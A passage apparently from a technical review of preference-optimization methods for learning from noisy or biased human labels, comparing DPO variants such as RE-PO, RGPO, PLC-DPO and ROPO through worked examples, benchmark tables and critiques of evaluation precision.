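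Most of these methods estimate a label's reliability by checking whether it agrees with how the model being trained ranks the two responses. That model has learned from the same labels, so it learns any bias that most of them share. Labels that follow the bias then appear reliable, while correct labels that would have reduced it appear wrong and lose influence.

For example, suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. A careful annotator is always right, while a biased annotator always picks the longer answer and so is right half of the time. The model has already learned to favour the longer answer with a margin of 2 on every pair. If RE-PO starts both annotators at an estimated reliability of 0.9, the first full update raises the biased annotator's estimate to 0.99 and lowers the careful one's to 0.77. With the model held fixed, further updates take the biased annotator's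 estimate to 1 and the careful one's to 0.5. At 0.5, an annotator's labels no longer affect the model, so it stops learning from the only annotator who could correct it. RE-PO's convergence theorem excludes this case by assuming a calibrated model.

Luo and colleagues simulated a systematic bias by tying the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the estimated and true preference directions. With random flips, the average angle was 0.38 for both DPO and RW-DPO. With flips tied to the feature, it rose to 0.59 for DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on correct labels. RW-DPO had the smallest angle of the seven methods in the biased test, so none of them removed much of the bias.

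One option is to freeze the model that judges the labels, so that its errors cannot grow as training continues. DPO's reference policy cannot do this directly because its implicit margin is zero on every pair, so the judge has to be an earlier trained model or one trained on other data. Khorasani and colleagues use auxiliary models to score only prompts they have not seen, which prevents a model from confirming a label it has memorised. But a bias that runs through the whole dataset affects the held-out prompts too.

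The case for freezing is mainly theoretical. Luo and colleagues prove that if RW-DPO starts close to the right direction, it stays close for a fixed number of rounds, but their upper bound on the error grows by a factor of at least 3.4 each round. The actual error may not grow, but the proof gives no reason to expect that repeated checking improves the direction.

A warm-up period delays the correction until the model has learned more from the labels. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, 17% to 42% of the labels that RW-DPO marked as suspect after one pass through the data were really flipped, depending on the noise rate. After a second pass, 24% to 50% were. This supports warm-up when flips are random. If flips are systematic, a longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn the bias. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips tied to a feature can turn the initial model in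 the wrong direction even when only a minority of labels are wrong.

An outside reward model may have different errors from the model in training, but it is poor at detecting dissent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap identifies pairs on which people strongly disagree. Ordinary reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Their score gaps were similar for disputed pairs and pairs with broad agreement. Models that predict a distribution of scores for each response did better, and the ones Zhang and colleagues designed had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65. If an ordinary reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, this is therefore only weak evidence that the label is a mistake, because people may disagree about the pair.

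A method can use a small trusted subset to determine which label direction is correct. The best evidence is the earlier Crowd-BT simulation, in which most annotators were wrong and a few comparisons with known answers corrected the ordering. The evidence from language models is weaker, because Qu and colleagues' weighting network usually did no better with verified labels than with a consistency test. A trusted subset works only if the people who verify it do not share the annotators' bias.

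Good training results alone don't show that any of these replies has worked. When Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO with randomly flipped labels, the flipped pairs' share of its correction was no larger than their share of the data, yet the trained models still beat DPO trained on clean labels. With RW-DPO, flipped pairs received 26% to 51% of the correction, but its win rates were about the same as PLC-DPO's.

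### When a minority preference looks like error

The third argument applies even if every annotator is careful and the model has no bias. If a method assumes one true preference for each pair, it assigns low reliability to annotators who consistently disagree with that preference. Their labels then lose influence, and the model moves further towards the majority.

How much this matters depends on why annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten causes, covering unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a server and the other displays a command prompt ready for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Unclear tasks played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while formatting played a part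 in 20% and 32% respectively. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as complexity, verbosity or an unclear prompt.

The researchers inferred these causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. Their classifications agreed with each other only moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. There is good evidence that most disagreement is not error, but it does not show that each annotator had stable preferences.

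Findings by Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a label can contradict the majority because the annotator had no stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, they compared ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts, 17% of the ratings for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

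Consistency can separate some of these cases, but removing inconsistent annotators can skew the ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently. For example, one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. It is still unknown whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

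An example shows how much influence a stable minority can lose. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers and 30% always prefer the shorter one, so nobody makes a mistake. DPO learns a probability of 0.70 for the longer answer, which matches the population. RE-PO then starts from this model and gives every annotator an initial reliability of 0.9. In each round shown in the table, it computes all the posteriors, updates the reliabilities, and fully fits the model to the result.

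| Round | Reliability, majority | Reliability, minority | Model's probability for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

By the third round the minority's estimated reliability is below one half, so RE-PO trains on the reverse of their labels. The final estimates fit every label by treating the longer response as always better and the minority as always wrong. A fixed reliability of 0.9 for everyone would be much less harmful, and the model would settle at 0.75. Knowing who gave each label helps to identify reliability, but here it makes the treatment of dissent worse.

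Real annotators also label pairs in which length doesn't matter. Suppose length decides one in five of the minority's labels and they agree with the majority on the rest. If the model is confident in the majority's ordering, the minority's reliability settles near 0.8. This lower reliability applies to all their labels, including correct ones about facts. On a pair with a margin of zero, a factual label from this group has a push of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a label from someone with a reliability of 1.

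### A confusion matrix for each annotator

A single reliability score cannot distinguish an annotator who makes random errors from one who often declares a tie. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* addresses this with RGPO, a method that gives each annotator a three-by-three confusion matrix. The rows are the possible true states of a pair (A is better, the two are tied, or B is better), and the columns are the labels the annotator can give. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives the column's label when the row's state is the true one.

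RGPO estimates the matrices with Dawid and Skene's form of EM before training the language model. For each pair, it multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probabilities of the annotators' labels given that state, then rescales the results to get a posterior over the three states. The language model is not used in this step, so RGPO avoids the form of self-confirmation described above.

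An even split between accurate annotators is evidence of a tie, even if none of them declared one. For example, when one response is better, four annotators might each pick it 90% of the time, pick the worse one 5% of the time, and declare a tie 5% of the time. On a tied pair, each picks A with probability 0.3, picks B with probability 0.3, and declares a tie with probability 0.4. Before any labels are seen, the three states (A is better, B is better, or they tie) are equally likely. If two annotators then pick A and two pick B, the posterior probability of a tie is 0.67. If three pick A and one picks B, the posterior is 0.82 for A and 0.18 for a tie.

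RGPO discards pairs whose most likely state is a tie and trains on the inferred direction of the others. It also weights each remaining pair by how far the annotators agreed. It first computes s, which is 1 when everyone who chose a side chose the same one and 0 when the votes, weighted by reliability, divide equally. The weight is then

0.5 [ tanh(s/λ) + 1 ]

At the default λ of 1, this formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous pair and 0.50 to an evenly divided one. Disputed pairs therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones. Using s itself as the weight, which removes evenly divided pairs, gave about the same length-controlled win rate as plain DPO.

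The paper adds RGPO to DPO, SimPO and IPO and tests it with two language models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Adding RGPO improved 32 of the 36 benchmark scores. The table shows the results for DPO with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, including versions of the method with one part removed.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
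| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Confusion matrices only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the confusion matrices, but they also reduce the amount of training data. With pooled votes, 12% of MultiPref pairs count as ties. With RGPO, 29% do, so the training set shrinks by about 19%. This explains the 19% reduction in training time that the paper presents as a benefit of the method. A comparison that discards the same number of pairs by a simple measure of disagreement would show whether the annotators' identities matter. The paper's closest comparison removes labels in which annotators had reported low confidence, which are only 4% of the total.

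The estimated reliabilities are also hard to interpret as accuracy. RGPO averages an annotator's probability of a correct label over the three true states, weighting each equally. Someone who is always right about clear pairs but never declares a tie therefore scores 0.67, and the average in MultiPref is 0.65. The lowest scores belong mainly to people who labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so RGPO treats all labels in the same list position as if they came from one person.

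RGPO's main assumption is that each comparison has one true preference. The paper describes this preference as a statistical summary of diverse opinions and says it isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the summary still favours majorities. If four randomly chosen people judge each pair in the example with a 30% minority, the longer answer wins a simple vote in 65% of pairs, the shorter one wins in 8%, and 26% are evenly split. Without the even splits, the longer answer wins in 89% of pairs. Giving the minority lower reliabilities would raise that share further.

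The confusion matrix cannot represent a preference for short answers either, because its rows and columns refer only to A and B. If the shorter answer is equally likely to be in either position, a consistent preference for it appears as random error. A matrix with rows and columns for "longer" and "shorter" would show the pattern, but the developer would have to know in advance that length mattered.

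### Checking annotators against themselves

A developer who is still collecting labels can measure more directly how careful annotators are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share *a* of the pairs attentively and guesses on the rest, and they compare two ways of estimating *a*.

The usual way to estimate an annotator's reliability is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The expected rate of agreement is (1 + ca)/2, where a is the fraction of pairs the annotator labels attentively rather than by guessing, and c measures how far the annotator and the expert share clear preferences. A fully attentive annotator with c = 0.4 agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and an annotator who guesses on half of the pairs but has c = 0.8 does too. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish unusual taste from low effort.

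Their alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice. The expected rate of agreement is (1 + a(1 − δ))/2, where δ allows for changes of mind by an attentive person. This rate does not depend on the annotator's taste, so the careful minority in the earlier example would pass. The formula assumes that the annotator attends to both copies of a pair or to neither. If attention varies independently and δ is zero, an annotator with a = 0.8 agrees with their own earlier label 82% of the time, while the formula gives 90%.

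Liu and colleagues calculate that, for three preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reliably separate careful annotators from less careful ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true preference rate for each pair. Using duplicate pairs instead required fewer labels over a wide range of settings, especially where most preferences were close to even. These results come from calculations with estimated preference rates, not from a trial with annotators.

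Liu and colleagues also study how to pay people based on these checks. A company could pay a bonus when the rate of agreement passes a threshold, or make pay rise in proportion to that rate. They compare both contracts with an ideal one in which the company can observe effort directly. The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks roughly as 1/n for proportional pay, where n is the number of checked pairs, and as 1/√(n log n) for a threshold bonus. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay and to a little less than half under a threshold bonus.

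Paying annotators for agreeing with an expert also rewards them for copying the expert's taste. Paying for self-consistency avoids this, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either would pass every check. The method also assumes that attentive people rarely change their minds, and the repeated ratings in PRISM cast doubt on that assumption. Because the method measures only carefulness, the developer still has to decide how to handle disagreement between careful annotators.

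### Keeping different preferences separate

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) divides people into types, each with its own rewards, instead of assuming one true preference. It trains the model towards the average reward across types, and proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels alone.

Two labels linked to the same person are enough to correct approximately for differences between people. If 30% of people always prefer the short answer and the rest never do, a randomly chosen person would pick it twice with probability 0.30. If everyone picks it 30% of the time, that probability is only 0.09. Subtracting 0.30² gives a variance between people of 0.21 in the first case and zero in the second, although 30% of anonymous labels favour the short answer in both. The correction adds a term for this variance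 to the DPO likelihood. In practice, a separate model learns to predict joint choices from linked labels on different prompts, so nobody has to label the same pair twice.

Ignoring the types can make DPO favour an answer that few people want. In one of the paper's examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks it first. A reliability method that amplifies small majorities would favour the medium summary even more strongly.

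If annotators of every type label every pair, a loss can recover the best policy exactly. Shirali and colleagues tested such a loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's ordering matched the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. But the loss uses only pairs on which all the types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind must discard the rest. Their alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the result to relabel the pairs. This keeps the disputed pairs, but the developer needs to know each annotator's type and have enough labels from each type to train its model.

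## Whether reweighting improves the trained model

Nearly every paper that introduces one of these methods reports a gain over DPO, but each uses its own data, models and judge, so comparing the methods requires training them under the same conditions. Cho and colleagues ran a broad comparison of this kind with six methods, and their own, PLC-DPO, came first.

### Six methods under the same conditions

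The comparison starts from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Every method trains for one epoch with the same optimiser, learning rate and LoRA settings. The training data come from UltraFeedback, Nectar-60k (60,000 pairs from a larger dataset), ORPO-mix-40k (a community mixture) and HH-Golden, which takes prompts from Anthropic's dialogues and replaces the preferred responses with better ones.

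The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then compares each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the same data, using up to seven sets of test prompts. There are 57 cells, one for each combination of dataset, starting model and test set. The table gives average win rates, so 50% means no gain over DPO. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | γ-PO | RE-PO | ROPO |
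|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 |
| All except HH-Golden | 42 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 49.5 |

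PLC-DPO's lead over DPO comes almost entirely from two datasets. HH-Golden supplies about 61% of it and UltraFeedback about 38%.

rDPO owes its second place to HH-Golden alone, and without that dataset it falls below DPO. The paper's citations leave it unclear which loss this baseline uses. If it is the debiased loss, it may do well on HH-Golden for a reason unrelated to noise. The chosen responses there are deliberate improvements, so few labels should be wrong, and a loss that pushes harder on every pair moves the model further towards good answers.

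One HH-Golden result is extreme. With Mistral on Anthropic's test prompts, PLC-DPO wins 99.4% of comparisons against DPO and rDPO wins 98.9%, while the other four methods win between 48.8% and 52.0%. Win rates near 99% suggest that the DPO model failed on these prompts, and the four methods that performed about as well as DPO probably failed in the same way.

ROPO trails PLC-DPO by only 1.1 points on UltraFeedback. That gap comes from Anthropic's test prompts, and on the other six test sets ROPO averages 60.5% and PLC-DPO 60.2%. But ROPO does much worse than DPO on HH-Golden and Nectar, and in one cell it wins only 12.7% of comparisons. γ-PO's lowest score in any cell is 42.5%, higher than the lowest score of any of the other five methods. This is expected, since γ-PO changes DPO very little.

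Cho and colleagues developed the winning method, PLC-DPO, and also ran this comparison. Their method may have benefited from more tuning than the baselines. They tried three presets on the test sets and cite the results as their reason for using the most aggressive one, while the baselines ran with the settings from their own papers, under the shared learning rate and β. Luo and colleagues, who developed a rival method, also found that PLC-DPO beat DPO, which gives it some independent support.

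### How precise the scores are

Two of the seven test sets, Vicuna and MT-Bench, have 80 prompts each. A win rate near 50% on 80 prompts has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 1.1 on UltraFeedback's 2,000. Every test set counts equally in the averages, so the two smallest contribute most of the sampling error.

The 57 cells are also less independent than they look. They come from ten trained models per method, one for each combination of dataset and starting model. Within a combination, every method is compared with the same DPO model, so an unusually good or bad DPO run shifts all their scores in the same direction.

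Cho and colleagues measured the variation between training runs for three methods on UltraFeedback, using three random seeds per method. They compared all the models with a single DPO run. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
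| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

DPO should score 50% against itself on average, but here it averages 41.3% on Vicuna across three seeds. The opponent is a fixed DPO model trained with one of those seeds, so one of the three scores is presumably that model against itself, at exactly 50%, and the other two must average about 37%. The fixed model was therefore unusually good on Vicuna, and a method that scored 45% against it could still be better than a typical DPO run.

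In this test, PLC-DPO and ROPO are clearly better than DPO on the two larger test sets. The difference between PLC-DPO and ROPO is small, and which of the two does better varies.

The scores also vary between experiments within the paper. In the main results, PLC-DPO with Qwen2.5-7B averages 65.7% across UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna. In a later test of its settings, the default version averages 58.3% with the same model and test sets, and none of the 24 variants exceeds 64.4%. ROPO has a similar discrepancy on Vicuna, where it scores between 71% and 74% with all three starting models in the main results. In the seed test, its three runs have a mean of 58.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so none of them can have scored above about 61.4. The paper does not name the model used in the seed test, but none of the three starting models has a main result consistent with those runs.

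Changing the judge makes a similar difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge of the same Vicuna answers from Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 76.9% to 61.3% and ROPO's fell from 71.9% to 55.0%. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude preferred PLC-DPO to DPO 56.8% of the time and ROPO to DPO 56.5%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. PLC-DPO beats DPO under both judges, but more than half of its lead on Vicuna depends on using the reward model as the judge.

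The overall averages for Dr.DPO, γ-PO and RE-PO are all within a point of 50%, which, given this much variation, shows no difference from DPO. PLC-DPO's gains on UltraFeedback and HH-Golden are too large to dismiss as chance, although their exact size is uncertain.

### The gain grows when labels are flipped

The main comparison uses the datasets' original labels, an unknown number of which are wrong. To measure the effect of noise, Cho and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in Nectar and ORPO-mix and retrained Qwen2.5-7B with each method. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three test sets. Prompt sampling alone adds an error of about two points to each average.

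| Method | Nectar, 0% | Nectar, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, 0% | ORPO-mix, 20% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| γ-PO | 47.7 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| rDPO | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 41.5 |

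PLC-DPO and ROPO improve results substantially as label noise rises, as methods for unreliable labels should. RE-PO and Dr.DPO gain eight or nine points on Nectar but about one point or less on ORPO-mix. γ-PO's results stay close to DPO's throughout, which is consistent with the calculation that a smaller target margin does little to limit the effect of a flipped pair.

ROPO filters out suspect pairs without reversing their labels. It scores about the same as PLC-DPO when 20% or 30% of labels are randomly flipped, which suggests that a method can cope with random flips without reversing labels. Filtering seems riskier when the labels are good, since ROPO's 25.9% on the original Nectar labels is by far the worst result in the table.

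That low score may also reflect a failed training run. If ROPO's model had been equally good at every noise rate, the rise in its win rate against DPO from 25.9% to 69.3% would be entirely due to DPO getting worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped would then win only 13% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels. In the Vicuna test below, the methods closest to DPO still win 27% to 39% at that noise rate. More likely, ROPO's first run on Nectar was unusually poor, or its filter behaved differently on that data.

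### Beating DPO on bad labels and matching DPO on good ones

When a method and DPO train on the same corrupted data, the method's win rate against DPO can rise because DPO deteriorates faster, so a rising win rate does not show that the method has undone the damage from flipped labels. A developer needs this comparison to choose a loss for a fixed dataset, but deciding whether to pay for cleaner labels requires comparing the method with DPO trained on clean data.

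Cho and colleagues made the second comparison with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on UltraFeedback with different shares of the labels flipped and compared every version with one DPO model trained on the original labels. The table gives win rates on Vicuna, and its first column comes from the main results for the same model.

| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
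| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

With 30% of labels flipped, RE-PO, Dr.DPO, γ-PO and rDPO all lose clearly to DPO trained on clean labels. Some of them may still beat DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Suppose that model would win 30% of comparisons with clean DPO. RE-PO wins 38.8%, so under the Bradley-Terry model it would beat DPO trained on the flipped labels about 60% of the time. RE-PO would look like a successful correction if it were compared only with that model, even though most of the damage relative to clean DPO would remain.

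PLC-DPO and ROPO stay above 50% even when 30% of the labels are flipped. Both score higher at 20% than at 10%, but this is probably chance, given the 80 prompts. PLC-DPO's lead is more convincing because it holds at every noise rate.

This lead is also hard to explain as noise correction alone. The PLC-DPO model beats the clean DPO model even though its training data has 30% more flips and so contains less correct information. Perhaps UltraFeedback's original labels contain many errors that PLC-DPO also repairs. The method may instead help for a reason unrelated to wrong labels, or the DPO model may be a weak baseline.

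*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; formerly wDPO) reports a similar result on safety training. Dr.DPO has a higher win rate with 30% of labels flipped (52.9%) than DPO has with the original labels (44.2%). Dr.DPO never reverses a label, so it cannot have recovered the information in the flipped pairs. Some of its advantage must therefore come from how it trains on the unflipped pairs.

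### Why RE-PO and γ-PO gain in their own papers

Cao and colleagues found that RE-PO improved on DPO with every model they tried, and Sun and colleagues found the same for γ-PO. But in Cho and colleagues' comparison, neither method beat DPO overall. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the scores are on different scales.

AlpacaEval 2 compares each model with a fixed opponent, whereas Cho and colleagues compare methods with DPO directly. On Mistral, DPO scores 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and RE-PO scores 35.5%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds across these comparisons, RE-PO would beat DPO head to head 58% of the time. However, the 35.5% comes from the setting that scored best of eight on the test benchmark, and the average of the other seven implies a head-to-head win rate of only 53%. On Llama, the scores are 40.8% for DPO and 44.1% for RE-PO, which also imply 53%.

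In the rerun with UltraFeedback as the training data, RE-PO scores 48.9% on Mistral and 51.2% on Llama. That leaves a difference of about two to four points to explain, which is no larger than the variation between DPO runs. RE-PO does worse with Qwen2.5-7B, at 44.0%, but retrained DPO models averaged 45.3% in the seed test, so even this might not be a real loss.

In the rerun, γ-PO scored 49.1% to 50.1% on the three starting models. The rerun could not have detected a true gain of about one point, the low end of the range that Sun and colleagues reported.

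The two sets of experiments also differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| Difference | In the methods' own papers | In the rerun | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned models for RE-PO | Models after supervised fine-tuning only | None, because neither side varied it |
| Source of responses | The starting model itself | Mostly other models | No direct test |
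| Labels | Reward-model scores, and human labels in RE-PO's MultiPref test | GPT-4 ratings on UltraFeedback | RE-PO gains with both kinds in its own paper |
| Settings | For RE-PO, the best of eight on the test benchmark | Published settings, with a shared learning rate and β | RE-PO's average gain on Mistral falls from 7.0 to 2.8 points at the other settings |
| Judge | Language models comparing answers with a fixed opponent's | A reward model comparing answers with DPO's | RE-PO's gain persists under a second judge, and γ-PO stays near 50% with Claude |

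The starting model could matter for RE-PO because RE-PO's posteriors depend on how the model itself orders the responses. A model with only supervised fine-tuning may order them less accurately than an instruction-tuned one. Testing this conjecture would require running RE-PO from both kinds of model on the same pairs.

The choice of β is another possible explanation. The rerun uses 0.01, so a given change in the model's log-probabilities produces a margin one tenth as large as it would at 0.1. Suppose training has shifted the log-probability difference between the two responses by 20 in favour of the rejected one. At β = 0.1 the margin is −2, as for pair C, and RE-PO with η = 0.9 cuts the push from 0.88 to 0.43. At β = 0.01 the margin is only −0.2, and RE-PO cuts the push from 0.55 to 0.43. Label smoothing at 0.1 would cut it to 0.45, so RE-PO is almost the same as smoothing at this β.

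Dr.DPO weakens in the same way, because its weights stay close to 1 when all the margins are small. PLC-DPO divides each margin by the recent spread of the margins, so its routing weights hardly depend on β. This could explain why PLC-DPO gains in the rerun while RE-PO and Dr.DPO do not.

There are two reasons for caution. A smaller β also lets the model move further from its starting point, which may restore some of the lost margin. And when Cho and colleagues removed the standardisation from PLC-DPO, it lost only 1.5 points, although small margins should then have hurt it too. Rerunning all six methods at several values of β would settle the question.

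### rDPO and Dr.DPO in other comparisons

Other papers include some of the same baselines, and their results often disagree. Qu and colleagues use a score that, when halved, equals the win rate against DPO trained on the same data, with each tie counted as half a win. The table gives the halved scores, so 50% again means parity with DPO. Liu and colleagues instead compared answers with the dataset's chosen responses, so their figures show whether a method beats DPO only when read alongside DPO's own score.

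| Comparison | Score for DPO | Smoothing (cDPO) | rDPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, summaries, 20–40% flips | 50 | 38–43 | 66–71 | 68–76 |
| Qu and colleagues, dialogue, 20–40% flips | 50 | 40–45 | 61–66 | 62–72 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, original labels | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 88.9 |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 50 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 47.4 |

Both rDPO and Dr.DPO clearly beat DPO in the first two studies but not in the third. Cao and colleagues also found no benefit from rDPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, rDPO scored 28.1% with Mistral, compared with 28.5% for DPO. With Llama, rDPO scored 37.3% and DPO scored 40.8%. They also tested Hölder-DPO, another robust loss, which is designed to remove the influence of extreme outliers. It scored 1.6 points above DPO with Mistral and 1.5 points below with Llama.

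Smoothing has more consistent results, doing worse than DPO in every row of the table. In the study by Liu and colleagues, it also produced more unsafe answers than DPO with all four models, according to the safety classifier MD-Judge. Cao and colleagues found both small gains and small losses when they added smoothing to DPO. Smoothing shrinks the learned margin even when the labels are correct, which would explain a general drop in performance.

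rDPO and Dr.DPO may have succeeded on safety data because they moved the model further than DPO did, rather than because they corrected labels. In that study, DPO raised Pythia's score only from 41.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 44.2%. Training lasted one epoch at a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so DPO may have moved the model too little. rDPO's debiased loss pushes harder on every pair, and Dr.DPO keeps pushing on pairs that the model already orders correctly, so both would move the model further.

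The test with flipped labels fits this explanation for rDPO. Its lead over DPO on Pythia fell from 2.3 points with the original labels to 1.1 points with 30% of them flipped, whereas a correction for flipped labels should help more as more labels are flipped. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO did worse with larger batches. They attribute this to the mixture of preference signals in a large batch, but larger batches also mean fewer updates in one epoch.

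When Liu and colleagues trained a DPO model for three epochs as a diagnostic, its accuracy on validation pairs stagnated or fell, which suggests that too little training does not explain DPO's weaker results. They did not report the safety of that model's answers, so the test is incomplete. Tuning DPO's learning rate, β and number of updates as carefully as the new method's settings would show how much of the new method's gain remains.

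A change that raises the safety score can also make the model worse in other ways. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues removed high-loss pairs entirely instead of applying their soft cap. The model gave unsafe answers slightly less often, but it did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and on MT-Bench, and it refused more harmless requests. Many of the removed pairs were evidently useful for training.

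All four studies inject noise at random, and their largest models have eight billion parameters. Their results do not show which method would work best against a systematic bias, or whether the ranking would hold for a much larger model.

### When the responses are worse than the model's own

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's original HH-RLHF dialogues, a comparison not included in the 57 cells. The responses in this dataset are old, and both responses in a pair can be worse than what the model would write itself. Against DPO trained on the same data, PLC-DPO scored 56.5%, ROPO 53.1%, rDPO 52.0% and RE-PO 46.7%.

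Every method eventually made the model worse as training continued, which these scores don't show. The decline came latest with PLC-DPO. After about 45% of training, it had a win rate of 87.8% on prompts like those in the dataset, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the baselines. It was also the only method whose best checkpoint got a higher reward on those prompts than the starting model; the other methods' best checkpoints got lower rewards.

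Reweighting cannot help when both responses in a pair are worse than the model's usual answer, because the label may be correct. Suppose the chosen response deserves a 3 for quality, the rejected one a 2, and the model's usual answer a 5. A perfect reliability estimate would give this label full weight, and training would then make the model favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Neither response shows the model how to write an answer that deserves a 5 or a 6.

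The update for a pair always changes the probability of one response relative to the other. A weight, a target margin or a posterior changes the size of that update, and a negative coefficient reverses its direction. If neither direction leads to better answers, the best coefficient is zero, which leaves the model unchanged. PLC-DPO's decline may have come later because its conflicting losses partly cancel and so change the model more slowly, although Cho and colleagues did not test this.

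Improving the responses is a more direct remedy. HH-Golden, for example, gives a model trained with DPO better responses to imitate. If new responses are too expensive, a developer can compare checkpoints with the starting model during training and stop when the answers begin to get worse.
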